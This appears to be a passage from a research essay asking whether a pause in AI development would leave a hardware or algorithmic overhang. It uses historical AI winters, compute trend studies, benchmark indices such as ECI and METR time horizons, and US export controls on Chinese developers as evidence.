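An AI winter can be used to test the effects of stored-up hardware only if researchers eventually get access to that hardware. Moravec claims that for thirty years they got almost none of it. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but an ordinary AI program had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) at both the start and the end of that period.

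| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Most of Moravec's explanation is in the column of prices. As computers became cheaper, the field bought more of them for more people, but hardly any faster ones. Military support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and for most of the 1970s researchers used ageing PDP-10s that ran at just under 1 MIPS. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but more groups had to share it. Some also doubted that speed mattered. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy,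 one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost $1,000, and nobody needed a cheaper one, so further improvements in hardware went into speed instead of lower prices. Moravec says the power available to individual programs then doubled every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. This rise began shortly after a funding slump, but it didn't require any new money. If this explanation is right, it would have happened during a slump too.

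His figures are rough but mostly consistent. Doubling every year from 1 MIPS would give 16 MIPS by 1994 and 256 by 1998; his own figures for those years are higher and imply a doubling every ten or eleven months. The hundred-thousandfold growth in general computer power matches the doubling times he gives elsewhere in the article, two years until 1980 and 18 months during the 1980s. "A good fraction of 1 MIPS" is vague enough to allow for a severalfold rise in the early decades, but not one anywhere near a hundred thousandfold.

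In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec's figures described the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one that any researcher could use. Some AI laboratories had Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors. Moravec replied that these had seen little use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer did 20. Supercomputers mostly went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. The 1-MIPS figure therefore seems to be a sound estimate of what an ordinary AI program could use, though it relies heavily on Moravec's own experience. He names a few exceptions, including computer chess, for which companies lent their best machines in return for publicity.

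Moravec's figures suggest that AI researchers in the 1990s began to benefit from the growth of hardware again, but did not close the gap with the fastest machines that had opened over the previous thirty years. The fastest supercomputers did about 1,000 MIPS in 1990 and at least a million in 1998, so an ordinary AI program was about a thousand times slower than the best hardware in 1990 and about two thousand times slower in 1998. The biggest machines cost tens of millions of dollars, and their owners had more valuable uses for them than AI research.

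Even this partial recovery brought progress. Moravec lists programs that could read text, recognise speech and steer cars over long distances. In 1996 a theorem-proving program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, longer than most people would have been willing to wait, so faster hardware was almost enough by itself to make the calculation practical.

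Hanson also objected that Moravec had picked fields in which speed was the obvious limit. Many AI researchers had deliberately avoided those fields because they thought the real limit was how much knowledge a program contained. Machine translation supports Hanson's objection. If Moravec's doubling times held until 2003, a dollar bought more than a hundred thousand times as much computing that year as in 1976, yet Systran's Russian translation improved only marginally over the same period. There is no obvious way to use extra speed to improve translations produced by hand-written rules, whereas a program that learns from examples can use it to learn from more of them.

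When Hanson pressed him, Moravec still thought that computing power determined the pace of AI progress under ordinary conditions, but he accepted that other bottlenecks would become important if someone gave a few researchers 100 trillion operations a second overnight. Researchers would be in a similar position after a pause during which chips kept improving.

He also worked out what would happen if sponsors dismissed all but 10 of 1,000 researchers and spent the savings on faster machines for the rest. In his example, those ten would have enough hardware for human-level AI in year 14, while the full thousand would not have it until year 20. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Sandberg gave much the same reason for expecting progress on missing algorithms to be slow.

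### Training compute after 2010

Training compute did eventually start growing much faster. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how much compute was used to train each of 123 notable machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2022. The amount doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, roughly in line with the improvement of chips, and every 5.7 months afterward. The estimates barely change if the dividing year is 2012 instead.

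The earlier trend comes from only 19 systems spread over 58 years, too few to confirm or rule out a flat stretch of thirty years. Its steady rise doesn't necessarily contradict Moravec's flat line, because Sevilla and colleagues looked at milestone systems, while Moravec looked at ordinary programs. Training compute depends on how long a computer runs as well as how fast it is, so researchers could also increase it by running the same machine for longer.

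Catch-up growth would have ended once the backlog was used up. Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable step in training compute around 2010, and the faster growth was still going twelve years later. At the new rate, training compute grew about 40-million-fold in those twelve years, compared with about 110-fold at the old rate. Researchers could get some of the extra compute from existing hardware by switching to graphics chips or training for longer, but such gains run out. To outpace chip improvement by that much for that long, developers had to keep buying more chips, so most of the change looks like it came from new spending.

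The dataset has a better candidate for a sudden jump in late 2015, when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, and other systems from large companies used ten to a hundred times as much compute as the existing trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues presume that the companies' larger budgets made this possible. If so, the companies already had a compute overhang. Compute for these large systems then grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months, as one would expect after a one-off release. Sevilla and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that the largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017.

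However, the step depends on which systems count as large. Sevilla and colleagues chose them by intuition, justified the choice statistically afterwards, and aren't confident in the distinction. Among record-setting systems alone, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015. The step also didn't follow a pause. The companies could have spent the money sooner but had not yet seen a reason to.

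### AlexNet

AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, is the strongest candidate for a jump after a period of neglect. It was a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that learns to detect small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions an earlier, pioneering example, LeNet, apparently from 1998. After that, most computer vision researchers preferred other methods for over a decade.

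AlexNet became known through a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs trained on 1.2 million images and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per image, and the error rate is the share of images for which all five were wrong. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) list the winning methods.

| Year | Winning method | Error rate |
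|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | About 26% |
| 2012 | Convolutional network (AlexNet) | 16.4% |

The error rate fell by about 2.2 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and by about 9.6 points the next year. At the earlier rate, the second fall would have taken a little over four years, so it came about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gets the same result. It also tries two other scales, on the reasonable assumption that errors get harder to remove as they become rarer. AlexNet is four years early if we expect the error rate to fall by a steady percentage each year, and six years early if we expect its reciprocal to grow steadily. All three figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

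That result is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it looks. The contest had run for only two years, so the past rate of progress comes from a single interval, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The threshold was also practically impossible to reach on the raw error rate. To be ten years early, AlexNet needed eleven years of progress, a drop of 24 points to an error rate of about 2%. The better of the human annotators AI Impacts uses for comparison got 5.1% wrong. On the reciprocal scale, the threshold was about 14%, and AlexNet missed it by only a couple of points. In a series this short, it is more telling that the error rate fell over four times as fast in 2012 as in 2011.

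Unused hardware played some part. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Anyone who knew how to use such cards for this could have bought them, so there was an overhang in the broad sense.

Researchers had lacked training data as well as hardware. ImageNet became available only in 2009, after a two-year labelling effort that relied on paid online workers. Before then, a researcher with a large neural network and a fast graphics card would have lacked a comparable set of examples to train on. How long the cards' potential went unused therefore depends on whether we count from when they became fast enough or from when there was enough data to use them.

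The losing method offers a partial check. Support vector machines had the same images in 2010 and 2011, and Bryan Catanzaro and colleagues had already published a way of training them on graphics processors in 2008. The best error rate was still 26%. Data and cheap chips were apparently not enough without the right method, and convolutional networks had waited since the 1990s without the data and the chips. When each ingredient does little without the others, there is no sensible way to say what share of the jump came from idle hardware. (Developers later matched AlexNet's accuracy with far less compute, so the amount of hardware that was "enough" depended on the method too.)

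Renewed funding is easier to rule out as the cause of AlexNet's success, since its two graphics cards cost very little. The large corporate budgets that Sevilla and colleagues describe appeared about three years later. Because this investment followed success, and the cuts of the 1960s followed disappointment, a chart of funding against performance can't show which caused the other.

If a pause were imposed on AI today, developers would already have methods that they know improve with more compute, and customers who pay for the results. No past AI winter began under those conditions. In 1966, for example, nobody had a method that could have used a much faster computer to produce good translations, and faster computers alone did little for existing systems. The slow recoveries from past winters are therefore weaker evidence against a rebound than they first appear.

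## Records of AI performance and whether they jumped

Other records of AI performance are longer than ImageNet's or combine many tests. None includes a full halt followed by a restart, but some include a slow period followed by a fast one, so we can at least ask whether developers were making up lost ground.

### Chess and Go

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their Elo ratings. The difference between two programs' ratings corresponds to an expected score, so a program rated 120 Elo points above its opponent should win about two-thirds of the available game points.

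AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Progress was very regular, and no jump put ratings ten or more years ahead of the trend. The only jump AI Impacts thinks worth mentioning came in 2008 and was four years ahead. The period includes the AI slump of the late 1980s and the highly publicized 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

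In 2008 the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings on two rival lists also jumped at about that time, although neither had changed its hardware. The Swedish jump was larger by roughly 120 points, and the average program on the Swedish list gained about the same amount. Grace therefore concludes that the new program and the new computer both caused large jumps. The part due to the computer is a small example of a compute overhang. Faster machines had been on sale for years, but the association's rules kept programs off them, and ratings rose as soon as the rules changed. No research was needed, because existing programs could already use a faster processor.

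The records for Go are much worse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading early programs, that the oldest ratings are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. Hardware also varied widely. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, an event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors for its match eleven months later. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* mentions that AI Impacts once described Go ratings adjusted for hardware as a particularly important case to check.

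DeepMind's own tests allow a rough adjustment for hardware. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) rated the large version of AlphaGo at 3,140, which was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the comparison, at 1,929. On a single computer with two graphics processors, AlphaGo's rating was 2,738, which preserves two-thirds of the gap. With one graphics processor it was 2,181, which preserves about a fifth. The size of the jump after adjusting for hardware therefore depends heavily on what one counts as ordinary hardware.

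Converting either figure into years would require a reliable past rate of improvement, which the old ratings don't provide. Programs were playing like strong amateurs by 2011, so AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early. Better methods soon removed the need for much of the extra hardware. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself, passed a rating of 5,000 in DeepMind's tests on a single machine. The World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie, the best human player, at about 3,700.

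### A jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Chess and Go ratings each measure one skill, and most tests of broader ability soon stop showing progress. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A model gets a higher score for doing well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it. The index can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are relative to those two.

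The table lists some of the models that held the highest score when they came out. Epoch AI recalculates the index as results arrive, so scores differ slightly between editions.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
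| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 19 |

The sharpest rise came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. The best score went up by 6.6 points in 84 days, or 0.23 years. With the earlier rate of 3.3 points a year, AI Impacts' formula gives:

years early = 6.6 ÷ 3.3 − 0.23 = about 1.8

This result depends on which past rate one uses. Progress was unusually slow between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI has fitted two trends over longer periods. The first uses data going back to December 2021 and rises 8.3 points a year before the speed-up. The second, from a newer analysis, is fitted to the leading models that had not been trained to reason and runs until February 2025.

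| Basis for the earlier trend | Points a year | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Leading models since December 2021 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Line through non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 0.6 |

The starting point in the last row is the trend line, which stood at about 132.6 on the day of the release. The 90% interval for o1-mini's score is 133.0 to 138.0, so the model may have been barely above the trend.

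None of these figures is close to ten years, but that threshold is very hard to reach here, as it was for AlexNet. At 3.3 points a year, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 164 to reach it, and no model scored that high until September 2026. A jump far too small for AI Impacts to record could therefore still matter a great deal to anyone worried about a pause.

### Why scores had been rising slowly

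Developers might have made slow progress in 2023 and early 2024 because training compute was growing slowly, or because they lacked a method that arrived in September 2024. That method is to train models to reason, which means working through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. It mainly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

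Training compute seems to have stalled. Epoch AI lists estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 2.7 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an increase of about 30% in 15 months. If compute had kept doubling every 9.9 months, the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for large systems, it would have nearly tripled.

But compute did not surge when scores did. GPT-5 used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about three times as much as GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. At the old rate, compute would have grown more than sevenfold in that time. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, nearly eight times as much as GPT-5, and scored three points lower. These estimates are rough, and the range for GPT-5 alone is 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Even so, it doesn't look as if developers suddenly used a backlog of chips for larger training runs.

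Comparing two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek comes closer to isolating the effect of the new method. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 133.1. DeepSeek then trained the same base model to reason, and released the result as R1 in January 2025. The extra training raised the total compute by 18%, to about 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the score rose by 6.6 points to 139.7, a gain as large as the jump of September 2024. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though larger initial runs still help.

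The DeepSeek comparison leaves out the extra compute needed to run a reasoning model, which generates far more text for each answer. Some idle potential probably did contribute, because developers already had chips that could run a model for longer on each answer. This was an overhang of the broad kind, since nobody could have used that potential before finding the method.

The estimated date of the speed-up does not quite fit this explanation. Epoch AI's best fit puts it on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-mini, and even the 90% interval ends in August. However, that analysis forces the trend lines before and after the break to meet. If scores jumped in September and then rose faster, this constraint would make the estimated date too early. Epoch AI has also acknowledged that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

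### Catch-up or a new trend

The faster growth has shown no sign of fading, whereas catch-up growth would fade. From September 2024 to June 2026, the best score rose in an almost straight line, at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 was close to the 165.3 that Epoch AI's trend predicted for its release date, and well within the 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. If the best score had kept growing at the earlier 8.3 points a year from June 2024, it would have reached only about 148. Judged by whether it fades, the faster pace is a new trend, like the one that followed the discovery of ceramic superconductors.

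One can also argue the opposite, that progress stalled in 2023 and early 2024 and developers then returned to roughly their earlier pace without recovering the lost time. The language model Gopher scored 104 in December 2021. Between Gopher and GPT-4, the best score rose by 17 points a year, faster than it has risen since 2024. A line through those two models' scores would reach 186 in September 2026, well above Astra's score.

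But starting the line three months later, with GPT-3.5, lowers the earlier rate to 7 points a year and the predicted score to 151, well below Astra. These early scores are very uncertain. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110 and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122, and Epoch AI advises caution about anything before 2023. We can be fairly confident from the index that progress sped up in 2024, but we can't determine whether the period just before was abnormally slow.

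Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for a speed-up more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only the earlier data each time, and checks how well each curve predicts later results. For three of the measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models fits best, with a one-off jump at the start and a slope two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well.

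The fourth measure comes from WeirdML, in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools. It shows no acceleration. This may be because developers haven't trained for such conditions, or because there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, skills that are easy to train with reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be weaker in other areas.

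### Why single benchmarks jump

Individual benchmarks show much larger jumps than the general index. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026, is a set of interactive puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. Humans can solve all the puzzles. The table compares models' ARC-AGI-3 scores on the foundation's standard test setup with their scores on the general index.

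| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.50% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 167 |

In the fourth column, the models gained about 12 points and the overall frontier stayed close to its trend, although the third column alone would suggest an extraordinary jump in 2026. The test setup also affects scores. On the day of its release, Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation let it use OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts, 37 percentage points higher than without them.

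A benchmark can turn steady improvement into a jump if it gives no credit for partial success. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model passes only if it gets every one right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 70% barely changes the benchmark's pass rate, while the smaller improvement from 90% to 95% raises it by 25 points.

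*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, which implied that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. In arithmetic, for example, the usual rule gave no credit unless every digit was correct. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher measure.

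This explains many of the jumps but maybe not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

A smooth line on the index doesn't prove that progress was smooth, either. The essay *General capability* compares ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. The size of each interval depends on the statistical model used to produce the scores, and a different model could widen some intervals and narrow others.

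Smooth measures are more useful for finding out whether a pause left an overhang, because scores on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 can jump without any pause. Jumpy measures are more useful for judging practical consequences, since most of these depend on thresholds. For example, a model that gets nine steps of a cyberattack right but fails the tenth has not broken in. If a developer made several years of progress in one training run after a pause, many abilities could cross their thresholds together, and people would have no earlier warning from intermediate models.

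### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in a way that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. From the results it estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. In the older METR data that Epoch AI lists, the horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4, 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

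METR's time-horizon record contains no jump in September 2024. The longest horizon rose from 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22.2 minutes for o1-preview, the larger model that OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini. That is a quarter of a doubling in 84 days, slightly slower than the 53 days or so implied by METR's first estimate of a seven-month doubling time. The intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, so a modest jump is still possible. Still, the clearest step in ECI does not appear in the best-known alternative, which is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from that step.

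Estimates of the doubling time have changed repeatedly:

- In March 2025, METR put it at about seven months, using data from 2019 onwards.
- In January 2026, after METR revised its tasks, the figure was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.
- In November 2026 the figure for recent models was about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports.

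METR had changed the tasks again, so the rise from 89 to 110 days doesn't mean that progress slowed in 2026. By the spring the best models were completing nearly everything in the old set, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes much longer tasks, for which METR has had to estimate how long a person would take. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Even before METR added the longest tasks, the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. With errors that large, a jump of one or two doublings in a single new model would be hard to distinguish from chance.

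Longer horizons on METR's tasks also haven't carried over fully to ordinary work. OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and autumn 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. These gains are big, but a model with a 50% horizon of a working week should do far better than 35% on a single day's work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that the horizon for real tasks, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models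 improved. If the new tasks were harder, the figures understate progress.

Models lag furthest behind on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A sudden rise in time horizons after a pause would therefore mainly show that models had improved at tasks with checkable answers.

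### A second speed-up since late 2025

The newest evidence of a change in pace comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, where METR studied unpublished data and interviewed staff for about eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research.

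Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, only modestly more than Epoch AI's figure of 14.

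Here too, the change could be a single step or a new slope. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up with Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and otherwise the same slope as before. He thinks the unreleased models that METR saw rule this out, but most people have to take that on trust because outsiders can't test those models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also allows that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal.

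If AI assistance is speeding up research, an overhang will be harder to recognise after a pause. Progress after the restart could easily be twice as fast as the average of the preceding years without any backlog of chips or ideas, because developers were already moving that fast when they stopped. To detect catch-up growth, an analyst would have to know the pace in the last few months before the pause, and a few months is too short for ECI or time horizons to measure it well.

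## Compute limits and training pauses since 2022

AI developers have had to do without chips or training runs several times since 2022. Chinese companies have had limited access to the best chips since October 2022. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its previous model. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for days or weeks. Unlike most researchers in the AI winters, these developers had proven methods and paying customers. No developer stopped all its work, and other companies or other kinds of research always continued.

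### Export controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above set limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models, and some equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. It could legally sell them in China until the department tightened the rules in October 2023. The US government has since changed the rules several times, sometimes loosening them.

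DeepSeek trained V3, its model of December 2024, on 2,048 of the weaker H800 chips in less than two months, according to its technical report. The report put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out all earlier research and experiments. To get around the slow connections between chips, DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication, and they saved computation by using less precise arithmetic. Chinese-made chips seem to have been a bigger obstacle. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a successor to its reasoning model R1 on Huawei chips, then gone back to Nvidia's.

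The controls are a kind of natural experiment, because they limited compute for one group of developers but not for their rivals. If progress depended almost entirely on compute, the restricted group should have fallen steadily further behind. The experiment can't show what happens when a restriction ends, because the US government has never fully lifted the controls.

### How far behind Chinese models are

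Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that open models were an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, behind between January 2023 and October 2025. It put the lag from January to late May 2026 at four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that the controls were working. In mid-2024 the best open model came from Meta, an American company whose chip purchases the controls did not limit. Epoch AI's test is also lenient. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's central score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag in 2026 grows to six months.

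Whether the lag grew or shrank also depends on the measure. The gap grew from 7 points to 8, but it shrank from about nine months of the leading developers' progress to almost seven. This is because they gained only about 9.4 points a year between March 2023 and October 2025, compared with the 14 points a year used for the later gap.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged behind the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare some of the best Chinese models of their time, each with the first American model that scored at least as high.

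| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model to score as high | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 125.3 | GPT-4 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | July 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 |

The gap between Chinese and US models does not widen steadily in these figures, but the individual figures are uncertain. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the gap has to be measured from the next model above, the next model below or a smooth line through the data. R1 came one month after o1, which scored higher, and four months after o1-mini, which scored lower. Epoch AI's trend line reached R1's score about two and a half months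 before R1 was released. All three estimates are defensible, but the largest is four times the smallest.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models harder for the public tests. On more specialised tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. However, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

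DeepSeek's own record looks more like what a compute shortage would produce. Its main model's training compute grew only 2.4 times between R1 and V4-Pro, released in April 2026, from about 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main model's score rose by 9.5 points in those 15 months, about half the pace of the frontier. In July, an updated version of the smaller V4 Flash model scored 5 points more than V4-Pro. The April version of V4 Flash had used only about a quarter of V4-Pro's compute. Unless DeepSeek trained the update for far longer, the gain came from better methods or data rather than a larger run.

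### Why the controls are a leaky test

The controls reduced Chinese developers' compute by less than the rules alone would imply. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek then trained V3 and R1 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules, so these models are little evidence of how the tighter 2023 rules affected developers. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, which the original rules didn't forbid.

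We can't tell from these sources how much compute each Chinese developer had, so we can't say how severe the shortage was. A stable lag could mean that compute matters less than people think or, equally, that the developers had more compute than the rules were meant to allow.

Followers can also learn from the leader by training their models on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By November OpenAI was seeing more attempts to distil its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Followers also benefit from published research, open models and simply knowing that something works.

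Copying matters more for the question of a pause than smuggling does. A developer short of compute can stay a roughly constant distance behind a leader it can copy, because the leader keeps running the expensive experiments. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives a rough idea of how much this can help. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, but R1 followed o1-preview, the first sign that reasoning models worked, after four months, though it didn't fully catch up. In a worldwide pause there would be no leader to copy, so the Chinese experience, like Britain's in the 1980s, mostly shows how fast one country can follow others.

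### GPT-5 and a smaller training run

OpenAI had plenty of chips in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the company very likely trained its flagship model, GPT-5, on less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. Previously, each new whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, about 15 times Epoch AI's central estimate of what it used.

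GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a disappointment. It used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. That would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the central estimate for GPT-5 but no higher than the top of the estimated range for that model. On ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

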